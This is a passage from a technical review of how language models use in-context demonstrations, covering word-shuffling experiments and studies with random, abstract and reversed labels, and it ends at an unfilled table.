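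The researchers tested the reordering model on two sets of 1,000 artificial sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can be the thrower, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about what choosing between the two names at random would give.

They then scrambled sentences from seven tasks and recorded whether RoBERTa still gave the same answer, using only items it had originally answered correctly. They used a regression to relate this consistency to the PMI, controlling for sentence length because longer sentences tend to have a higher PMI.

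The fitted curve for SST-2 was almost flat because RoBERTa nearly always kept its answer, even for sentences whose order was hard to recover. The curve was steep for RTE, where RoBERTa had to decide whether one text follows from another. Its consistency was high when the order was easy to recover and close to random when it wasn't. The curves were also steep for COPA and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

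The average effect across tasks is less certain than this contrast. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy describe it as significant, but the interval around their estimate of 1.87 just includes zero, running from −0.09 to 3.67.

Their result for film reviews also fits the redundancy explanation less well than it might seem. If the model kept its answers by working out the original word order, it should have changed more of them when that order was hard to work out. A flat curve suggests that word order usually did not affect the label, whether or not the model could recover it.

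PMI is also limited because it counts bits of information regardless of whether they affect the sentiment. Suppose "This is not bad, it is good" and "This is not good, it is bad" are the only sensible arrangements of their seven words and are equally likely. Word order then adds only one bit, so the PMI is nearly as high as for a review with a single possible order, even though that bit determines the whole sentiment.

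### Restoring the order with a language model

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, restored the order of scrambled text and measured how much accuracy recovered. Their method, which has no access to the original sentence, starts with the words in random order, cuts the sequence in several places and rearranges the pieces. If GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, assigns the new sequence a higher probability, the method keeps it and repeats the process.

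They gave the results to BERT models that had been fine-tuned on normal text. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order restored with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |

Randomly shuffling the words lowered BERT's score on film reviews by 11.2 points, and using GPT-2 to restore the order recovered 5.3 of those points. GPT-2 received only the scrambled words, so the information needed for that gain must have survived the shuffle. BERT couldn't use that information when the words were in such an unusual order, so it wasn't fully restoring the order by itself.

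The remaining 5.9 points are harder to explain. GPT-2 searches for the most probable order, which may not be the reviewer's, and a probable but wrong order can change what a "not" or a "but" applies to. On RTE, restoration recovered the entire loss, so shuffling appears to have destroyed little information that the task needed. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy's steep RTE curve is compatible with this if the order of most sentences in the task can be inferred from their words.

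Whitammer and colleagues also scrambled the last seven words of a passage, leaving the earlier text intact. GPT-2 ranked the true order as the most probable of all 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. For unpunctuated Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 20 words, annotators judged more than half of the reconstructions to have a similar or identical meaning to the original, but the share dropped sharply for longer sentences.

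By 2024, researchers could ask a chat model to put scrambled words back in order. *Word Order's Impacts*, by Zhao and colleagues, used GPT-3.5-turbo to test whether answers stay stable because word order is redundant or because models don't rely on it. The model was asked both to restore scrambled questions and to answer them. Scrambling lowered its score by 0.1% on multiple-choice questions about computer science, but by 35% on questions about whether one person was born before another. Swapping the names in "Was Richard Nixon born before John F. Kennedy?" reverses the answer, much like the review with "good" and "bad".

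Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model relies on word order, and that their results neither confirm nor rule out redundancy. None of their four datasets was for a sentiment task.

### Results from 2026

Newer models can cope with far more severe scrambling, provided that the words themselves survive. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected the reasoning that three models wrote while solving problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They altered each text, gave it back to the model that had written it and made the model answer at once. The percentages of correct answers were:

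| Reasoning given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Random words with the same frequencies | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Shuffling the words across an entire solution did not lower DeepSeek's accuracy, lowered OLMo's by only 0.3 percentage points, and left GPT-OSS with about two thirds of its accuracy. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, lowered accuracy drastically.

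A finished solution usually contains its answer, so the task was partly to find a number among the shuffled words, as a model can find "thrilling" in a scrambled review. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's unshuffled reasoning lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. The results were quite different for programming problems, where the model had to produce working code. Shuffling the words cut OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.3% and roughly halved DeepSeek's.

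Chen, Liao and colleagues also compared OLMo with a version that had only been pretrained. On the mathematics problems with shuffled words, the pretrained version scored 78.3% and the finished model 77.7%. They infer that tolerance of shuffled words comes from pretraining. If the same is true of reviews, stable answers to shuffled queries come partly from pretraining, which is nearly the opposite of how they are interpreted in the shuffling test.

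Their random-word condition would improve the sentiment test as well. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews positive, whether or not the words are shuffled, and also labels 90% of random word lists positive. Its answers would look stable, but they might not depend on the query at all.

Kang, He and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* that a model often doesn't have to restore the order of a scrambled text to understand it. Their OrderProbe test uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order. They gave twelve models every possible scramble and asked for the original expression and its meaning.

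Without demonstrations, the best of the twelve models restored 31.1% of the expressions exactly and the worst 12.2%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The models could often explain an expression they had failed to put in order. They included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason before answering raised its score from 20.1% to 62.2%.

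A model that partly understands a shuffled text can also misread it in a way that changes its sentiment. One Chinese expression literally describes toppling cities and states but means that a woman is extremely beautiful. Given its characters out of order, Qwen-3-8B explained it as the fall of a country or city, which replaced a positive meaning with a negative one.

How much word order matters depends on the task, even within one kind of model. *Out of Order* showed that BERT and its relatives kept most of their sentiment labels after the words were shuffled. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual models of the same family on predicting missing words, the task they were first trained on. The models predicted 44% and 33% of the missing words correctly in normal text, but close to none in fully scrambled text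 in every language tested.

Scrambling also changes models' internal representations substantially, which a stable label doesn't reveal. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured, for each of 16 models, how far apart its internal representations of different sentences were, then correlated these distances between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received the same sentences with their words scrambled.

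In the first layer of the network, the scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones. The gap widened through the middle layers, which suggests that early layers mostly represent which words are present and that word order matters later. Wu and Khosla compared different models with each other, so their figures don't measure how much shuffling changed any one model's representation of a sentence, or show that its answer would change. A model needs only a small part of its representation of a sentence to label the sentiment, and that part could survive even if shuffling disrupts much of the rest.

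### What the answers can and cannot reveal

If a model gives the same answer after the words are shuffled, and isn't just ignoring the query, it either inferred the label from the words alone or recovered enough of their order. For film reviews, the first explanation is more likely in most cases, because the SST-2 curve is flat and single words can strongly indicate sentiment. Under either explanation, the model could have learned the link between the words and the label from pretraining or from the examples in the prompt.

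Suppose the query is the scrambled sentence about thrilling performances. One model answers "positive" without using the labels in the demonstrations, because it learned in pretraining that "thrilling" is praise. Another learns from the demonstrations that praise is labeled "positive". Both will keep their answers after the shuffle, because the word "thrilling" and the demonstrations are unchanged. The second model also needs pretraining, since "thrilling" may not appear in any demonstration and the model must have learned that it is similar to "wonderful", which does appear.

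Changed answers are no easier to interpret. An answer may change because the word order carried information, as in the review with "not", or because shuffling made the text so strange that the model handled it badly, as the accuracy regained with GPT-2 suggests. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* raises the same caveat about its own results, because scrambling both removes word order and makes the text ill-formed. Both problems would affect even a model that learned the task entirely from its demonstrations, because it would still have to read the query.

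Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose with the number of demonstrations, but this doesn't resolve the question either. More demonstrations may strengthen the link between words and labels, or they may equally help the model give a usable answer in the right format or make sense of disordered text. Kang and colleagues found that three worked examples improved the recovery of scrambled expressions more evenly than asking for reasoning did, though their test didn't involve sentiment labels.

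In all of these shuffles, the demonstrations still support the same labels as pretraining does, so an experimenter has to change the demonstrations to find out which of the two a model follows.

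## Evidence from demonstrations with random, meaningless or corrupted content

Randomizing the labels in the demonstrations removes the usual labeling rule, while reversing them supplies the opposite rule.

Random labels follow no rule on average, but the labels in a single prompt can follow one by chance. In a four-shot prompt with two possible labels, all four labels are correct in one prompt out of 16 and all four are wrong in another one out of 16, so one prompt in eight has either ordinary or fully reversed labels. With 16 demonstrations this hardly ever happens, and about 92% of prompts have between five and eleven correct labels.

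Abstract labels such as 0 and 1 take away the meaning of the label words but keep the pairing consistent. Suppose a model would be right 80% of the time whether it relied entirely on its prior or entirely on the pairs in the prompt. On a balanced two-label task, the four kinds of labels would then give these scores:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy, relying only on the prior | Accuracy, relying only on the pairs |
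|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Random | 80% | about 50% |
| Reversed, scored against the original labels | 80% | 20% |
| Abstract, scored against the matching symbol | about 50% | 80% |

### Random labels in 2022

Min and colleagues found results close to the middle column. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and used two methods to get answers from each, for 12 combinations. The direct method, which is the usual one, picks the most probable label. The channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

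The 26 datasets covered 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged results over five random selections of demonstrations. Because their resources were limited, they used only six datasets and three selections for the two largest models.

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The gap also stayed small as the number of demonstrations varied from 4 to 32. It was between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except in classification with four demonstrations, where it was 4.4 points.

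They also tried making every label wrong, which on a two-label task means reversing them. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further to use demonstrations, kept 92% of its improvement over zero-shot in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

If the correct pairing contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must be helping. Min and colleagues distinguished four things that a demonstration conveys and removed them in turn:

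| What a demonstration conveys | In the film-review prompt | How the researchers removed it | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between texts and labels | This review is positive | Random labels | 0–5 |
| The kind of text | The texts are film reviews | Random sentences from another collection, with random labels | A further 3–16, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| The label set | The answers are "positive" and "negative" | Random English words as labels | A further 5–16 with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
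| The format | A label follows each text | Only the texts, or only the labels | Scores near or below zero-shot |

They concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels. A model may ignore the task that the demonstrations define and use its prior instead. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth later disputed this.

Two details of the experiments weaken the conclusion. The classification results for different numbers of demonstrations came from MetaICL, the model least affected by random labels, with losses of 0.1 to 0.9 points. Also, several models using the direct method were not significantly better than random guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels couldn't lower their performance much.

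### Large effects behind small averages

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hid large effects on some tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. Min and colleagues acknowledged some of this variation in their own results. For example, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on sentiment in financial news.

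To measure the effect on each dataset separately, Yoo and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy y against the percentage s of correct labels:

y = β₀ + β₁s

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. In their set-up it averaged 0.309 over 17 datasets, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, going from all correct labels to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points, much more than the average drop of 2.6 points that Min and colleagues reported for classification.

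Their other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the harm done by random labels with the whole benefit of the demonstrations:

ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − zero-shot score)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 75% with random ones and 60% with no demonstrations, correctly labeled demonstrations add 20 points, and randomizing the labels removes 5 of them. The ratio is 0.25, so a quarter of the benefit depends on the labels being right.

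Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method in this comparison, and they found that the channel method and longer task descriptions in the prompt each made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues measured classification performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate labels.

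The choice of score matters most when one label is much more common than the other, as in the hate-speech dataset. For example, if 90% of the posts in a collection are harmless, a model that always repeats the most common label in its prompt will be 90% accurate with correct demonstrations, because it labels every post harmless. When the demonstration labels are reversed, it labels every post hateful and is 10% accurate. Its accuracy falls by 80 points even though it has learned nothing about which posts are hateful. Its macro-F1 score falls by only 38 points, from 47 to 9.

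Yoo and colleagues suspected something similar and repeated the test on datasets with a dominant label, but with equal numbers of demonstrations for each label. Sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. The dominant label therefore explains only part of the effect.

They also found that sensitivity was below 0.1 mainly on tasks where the models barely beat guessing. Low sensitivity to wrong labels is therefore informative only if the model does well with correct ones.

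### Task recognition and task learning

Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile the two sets of results by separating task recognition from task learning. They define task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task and applies its prior, by an equation that holds when the model does nothing else:

p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x_test is the query, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the demonstrated texts and labels. On the left, the model's prediction depends on the texts paired with their labels. On the right, it depends on the same texts and labels as two separate lists. Since the two sides are equal, the pairing doesn't affect the prediction.

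In task learning, the model uses the pairs themselves, so the equation fails.

The four-shot film prompt at the start contains two positive and two negative labels both before and after a label reversal. The two lists are unchanged, so under the definition a model capable only of task recognition would keep every answer. If a model's answers change, it is using the pairing or the order of the labels. Order could explain the change because, although the equation ignores it, a real model may give extra weight to the last label before the query.

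Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt:

- Gold prompts have ordinary wording and correct labels, so a model can use both abilities.
- Random prompts have the same wording but labels drawn by chance, which leaves only task recognition.
- Abstract prompts have numbers, letters or symbols as labels and no wording that reveals the task.

Models tend to treat even an abstract label such as "0" as negative, so the researchers drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt. In one prompt 0 might stand for positive reviews, and in the next for negative ones. A model that recognises the sentiment task but ignores the pairs can't know which symbol means positive, so it will be right only half the time. Abstract labels therefore isolate task learning, because any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the pairs.

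The comparison used 16 classification datasets and three families of models: GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT. The models ranged in size from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5.

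With abstract labels, small models barely improved with more demonstrations, but large models improved steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they had with correct, meaningful labels. The largest LLaMA model didn't reach that level, though its accuracy was rising too. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with abstract labels than with random ones.

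These curves explain much of the earlier dispute. For small models with eight demonstrations, the gap between correct and random labels was insignificant, as Min and colleagues had found. The gap grew with model size and the number of demonstrations, because scores rose with correct labels but not with random ones. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments had used models with at most 13 billion weights and no more than 16 demonstrations.

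The large models could learn a link between inputs and labels from consistent pairs, but their performance stayed flat and above chance when the labels were random. A model that depended on the pairs alone would have fallen to chance, so the large models must still have been using their priors.

Accuracy with abstract labels also rose faster for sentiment tasks than for natural language inference, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related. Pan and colleagues think models rely more on pretraining for natural language inference, the harder task.

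They add a caveat about the word "learning". A model given abstract labels might connect the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept it already has, which they say one could consider "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". This is very plausible for film reviews, since the prompt only has to supply new names for praise and complaint, as when "cold movie" is labelled "bar". Tests with abstract labels therefore show that a model learned the names of the categories, but the categories themselves may come from pretraining.

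Models no longer need to be very large to learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that classify sentences using such labels. In 2023, researchers had found this ability only in large models. Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning can still hold, but whether task learning appears depends on how developers train a model as well as on its size.

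### Corrupting instructions, texts and reasoning

In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024), Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues separately corrupted four parts of the prompt: the task instruction at the top, the demonstrated texts, their labels, and the short question that follows each text, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" They tested ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on ten datasets, using four demonstrations.

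Nine of the models lost between 0 and 6 points on the classification tasks when the demonstrations had wrong labels from the correct label set. The exception was Llama-2-70B, the largest pretrained model in the study, which lost 18.6 points. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that large models make more use of the pairing of inputs with labels.

Other changes had these effects on the average score over all ten datasets:

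| Prompt | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | OPT-66B | Llama-2-70B | OPT-30B-IML-MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without instructions | 28.1 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| Complete prompt | 40.7 | 45.9 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Random words as instructions | 40.4 | 42.6 | 48.2 | 49.8 |
| Demonstrated texts from elsewhere | 41.7 | 40.7 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| Random words as labels | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 46.5 |

Instructions made of random words helped GPT-2 XL almost as much as real ones, raising its score from 28.1 to 40.4, compared with 40.7 for real instructions. Llama-2-70B gained 15 points from real instructions and nothing from random words. It also lost 14 points when the demonstrated texts came from another source, while GPT-2 XL lost none.

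The researchers still required answers to match the original labels exactly, so a model that copied the random label words from its demonstrations would score zero, however well it understood the text. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't mean that the models lost the ability to do the task. OPT-30B-IML-MAX, which had extra training in following instructions, still scored 46.5, possibly because the task instructions can list the real labels.

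Repeating text also helped, even when the text was nonsense. Llama-2-70B scored 0.7 when a short question made of random words followed the query but none of the demonstrations. Adding the same question to one demonstration raised the score to 37.7. The prompt then contained an example of a label following those words.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, corrupted the reasoning in demonstrations. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to reach the same answer of 39.

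They gave such demonstrations to a 2022 version of OpenAI's InstructGPT and tested it on 800 school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K:

| What the demonstrations contained | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Valid reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 |

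Demonstrations with invalid reasoning kept 81% of the score achieved with valid reasoning, or about 73% of the improvement over demonstrations with answers alone. When the model reached a correct answer after seeing invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always valid. Evidently, the demonstrations showed the model that it should reason step by step, and it did the arithmetic as it had learned to in pretraining.

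The model did copy some faults. After demonstrations whose reasoning was irrelevant to their questions, its own reasoning was irrelevant in 15 of the 20 cases the researchers examined. These demonstrations also ended in wrong answers, whereas the ones with invalid reasoning kept the correct answer, so the two results are not directly comparable. For the same reason, the result for invalid reasoning is not evidence that a model would ignore a false label.

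### Newer models and wrong labels

More recent replications have found that labels matter more than Min and colleagues reported. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) repeats their procedure on 16 of their datasets, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The models' accuracy varied substantially with the share of correct labels. These models are smaller than most of those from 2022, so size alone can't explain the difference. Newer training methods or details of the prompts may explain it, given how much prompt details affected Yoo and colleagues' results.

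The choice of demonstrations also matters. Min and colleagues picked theirs at random, but many practical systems search for labelled examples that resemble the query. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied such a system for sorting political texts, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Similar examples generally raised the scores, while randomly chosen ones lowered them in all 12 comparisons.

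Much of the benefit came from the labels. On the two datasets with substantial gains, a program that picked the most common label among the same examples, without using a language model at that step, achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, about three quarters of the examples found for a typical query shared one label, so the answer was usually visible in the prompt.

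The researchers then swapped two common labels in the demonstrations, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and left the texts and written definitions unchanged. Llama's F1 score against the original labels fell from 0.806 to 0.430 on the Pakistani reports, but only from 0.570 to 0.543 on party manifestos. Even for a model with 70 billion weights, how closely it follows false labels can vary greatly between tasks.

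Demonstrations with correct labels can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews from SST-2 so that their sentiment changed, updated the labels to match, and used the reviews as demonstrations. A typical edited review was "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. When all 32 demonstrations were edited this way, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected.

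Qiu and colleagues suggest that so many negations lead a model to treat reversal as part of the task. A similar explanation is that the model relies on word associations. If it responds to "wonderful" but not to "can't", the labels are in effect reversed, although every one is correct.

As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". This hurt performance only mildly, and the newest models lost little or nothing. Min and colleagues had found much larger losses with unrelated texts, but Qiu and colleagues' models needed the demonstrations less because an instruction naming the task and both labels accompanied every demonstration and query.

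The clearest example of wrong labels helping comes from Krishna Kumar (2025), who tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. It scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled ones and 71.6% with eight whose labels were reversed. The reversed demonstrations provided about 82% of the improvement that correct ones did, even though a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would have scored zero.

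Krishna Kumar had excluded answers that matched no label, so the gain didn't come simply from the model learning to write a valid one. Reversed demonstrations beat the zero-shot score on only one of eight tasks, QQP, where the model's prior was unusually weak. Still, the demonstrations helped a great deal there, even though most of the model's answers contradicted the labels in them. An improvement over zero-shot therefore doesn't show by itself that a model learned the link between texts and labels from its prompt.

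## Evidence from demonstrations with reversed labels

Reversing every label is a better test than randomizing the labels because it gives the model a consistent rule to follow. If a model keeps its usual answers when the labels are random, it may be unable to use the labels at all, or it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining only because the labels follow no rule.

On a two-label task, accuracy before and after the reversal gives a rough estimate of how many answers switched. Call accuracy with correct demonstrations a, accuracy with reversed ones a′ (both scored against the original labels) and the share of answers that switch f. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to switch, then

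a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

and therefore

f = (a − a′) / (2a − 1)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 35% has switched about (0.80 − 0.35) / 0.60, or 75%, of its answers. An estimate near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that guesses, or always gives the same label on a balanced task, produces the same estimate. An estimate well above 50% is hard to explain unless the model followed the demonstrations.

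### Large models followed the reversed labels in 2023

Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. They tested the models on 100 queries from each of six datasets, including SST-2 film reviews, financial news and hate speech. The prompts contained no instruction, only lines marked "Input" and "Output", but labels such as "Positive Sentiment" still revealed the task.

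Varying the share of reversed labels shows whether a model responds to the rule that most labels support. With 25% reversed, most labels still support the usual rule, and with 50% reversed, they support no rule. When more than half are reversed, a model that follows its demonstrations should score below 50%.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed. By the formula above, it switched about 84% of its answers. If it had switched all of them, it would have scored 9.7%, so the prior still seems to have influenced some answers despite 32 contrary demonstrations. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%.

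Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat, often above 50%, even when every label was wrong. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger. They did not think this was obvious in advance, since larger models presumably have stronger priors.

The three PaLM models provide the best evidence for this conclusion, because they had the same training data and differed only in size. Results from OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. With reversed labels, the accuracy of the largest original GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion weights, fell to chance but not below it, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models. But it had also scored no better than chance on two of the tasks with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also differed from GPT-3 in its training.

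The one exception was a dataset for separating subjective sentences from objective ones, on which accuracy fell in every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the models had a weaker prior for what counts as a "subjective sentence" than for what counts as positive.

### Learning a rule without being able to reverse one

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with foo and bar, which have no usual meaning to override. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. Two of the three Codex models (OpenAI models for writing code) scored about as well as guessing on hate speech detection and on RTE, where the model judges whether one text follows from another. The third, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%.

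The film-review task, SST-2, was easier. With foo and bar as labels, even the smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, scored 80%, and the medium-sized text-curie-001 scored 94%. When the researchers instead reversed the sentiment labels and measured how well text-curie-001 followed them, it scored 74 points lower than with foo and bar, which suggests that it followed the reversed labels on only about one review in five.

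text-curie-001 could learn from its demonstrations which reviews were foo and which were bar, but it rarely labeled positive reviews "negative" when the demonstrations reversed the labels. A model that fails the reversal test may therefore still be able to learn from demonstrations. The test measures whether that learning is strong enough to override the prior from pretraining.

Two further experiments show the limits of this learning. One used demonstrations from SST-2 and queries from Rotten Tomatoes, another film-review dataset, still with foo and bar as labels. Accuracy fell from 80% to 54% for text-ada-001 but only from 94% to 90% for text-curie-001, so the smallest model seems to have learned something rather narrow.

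The other test consistently replaced words in each prompt with other words from the same prompt, so "movie" might become "guilt" wherever it appeared. When every word was replaced, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. The texts and labels were still linked in principle, but the models could no longer use what they had learned about the words in pretraining.

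### Training can strengthen or weaken the prior

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks written as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning tasks whose labels were foo and bar, by an average of 9.6 points for the model with 8 billion weights. But when every label was reversed, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, so none of them mostly followed the reversed labels. Instruction tuning seems to have improved learning from demonstrations, but to have strengthened reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

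This may not be true of every kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it followed reversed labels better than the original GPT-3 did. Wei and colleagues left these two models out of their comparison because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* presents a remedy. The researchers trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000, so the model could do well only by using the input-label pairs in its prompt. None of this training used reversed labels.

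They then reversed the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key, using four demonstrations per class and datasets the model had not trained on. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance, which means it kept giving its usual answers. Symbol tuning raised the score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model.

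After symbol tuning, the models' average performance was still not significantly better than guessing. They did much better on three datasets, so the average probably combines tasks on which they followed the reversed labels with tasks on which they did not.

With ordinary labels and instructions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the largest model's rose from 82.2% to 84.4%. The researchers suspect that the smallest model overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge.

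### A theory of why larger models are swayed more

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a mathematical explanation. They suggest that a small model relies mainly on the few most important features, while a large one also uses less important features and so is more affected by noise in its prompt.

They worked this out for two toy models. The first predicts a number for a query x from M demonstrations, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, its prediction is

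ŷ = (1/M) × sum over i of yᵢ (xᵢᵀ U x)

The inputs are lists of numbers, and U is a table of weights learned in pretraining. The expression in brackets measures how similar a demonstration is to the query, so the prediction is an average of the labels that gives more weight to similar demonstrations.

The size of the model is the rank of U, the number of independent directions in the data that the model can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most. They suggest that in sentiment analysis these directions could correspond to words like "positive" and "negative", and the less important directions to words like "even" and "just".

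Now suppose that the labels depend only on those r directions. A larger model, of rank r′, then has nothing useful to gain from its additional directions, and after pretraining on long prompts its extra error is approximately

extra error ≈ (r′ − r)/M × (S + σ²)

S is the strength of the signal, and σ² is the random noise in the labels. With 16 demonstrations and eight additional directions, the extra error is half of (S + σ²). The gap between the two models grows with noisier labels and shrinks with more demonstrations.

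The theory treats wrong labels as random noise, which suits a prompt where some of the labels are wrong. Reversing every label involves no randomness. In the first toy model, changing the sign of every yᵢ changes the sign of ŷ, so a model of any size would follow the reversed labels and reverse all its predictions.

Shi and colleagues' second toy model must determine whether two hidden features have the same sign. Its units come in matched pairs. Reversing every label only swaps the values of the two units in each pair, which leaves their sum unchanged, so the model would give the same answers as before, again at any size.

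The difference comes from pretraining. The first toy model is trained on every rule and its exact opposite equally often, so it has no prior in favour of either, while the second model's pretraining never includes the opposite rule. Neither reproduces Wei and colleagues' finding that a small model keeps its answers and a large one switches them. The theory therefore explains large models' greater sensitivity to scattered errors better than it explains why they follow a consistent reversal.

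Shi and colleagues found results in real models that agree with the earlier findings. They gave 16 demonstrations to Meta's Llama models, which had up to 70 billion weights, and tested 1,000 prompts per dataset. As the share of reversed labels grew, accuracy fell more in larger models than in smaller ones. The pattern was similar or stronger in models without instruction tuning.

They also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured attention, which is how a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. In the last layer, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights attended mostly to the review, while the version with 70 billion attended to both the review and the irrelevant sentence. This fits the idea that larger models use more features, but it does not show that the extra attention caused them to follow the wrong labels.

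### Eight small models in 2025

Krishna Kumar drew a much stronger conclusion about small models in a paper subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels". Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations in total.

The main evidence for the conclusion is the "semantic override rate", which has to be zero because no answer can match both the original label and its opposite. The abstract describes the rate as correctness under the reversed meanings. That would be a sensible measure, but it is what the paper reports separately as prompt alignment. The table gives prompt alignment on SST-2 for all eight models, and its last column uses the formula for f:

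| Model, SST-2, eight demonstrations | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, reversed labels | Answers matching reversed labels | Estimated share switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
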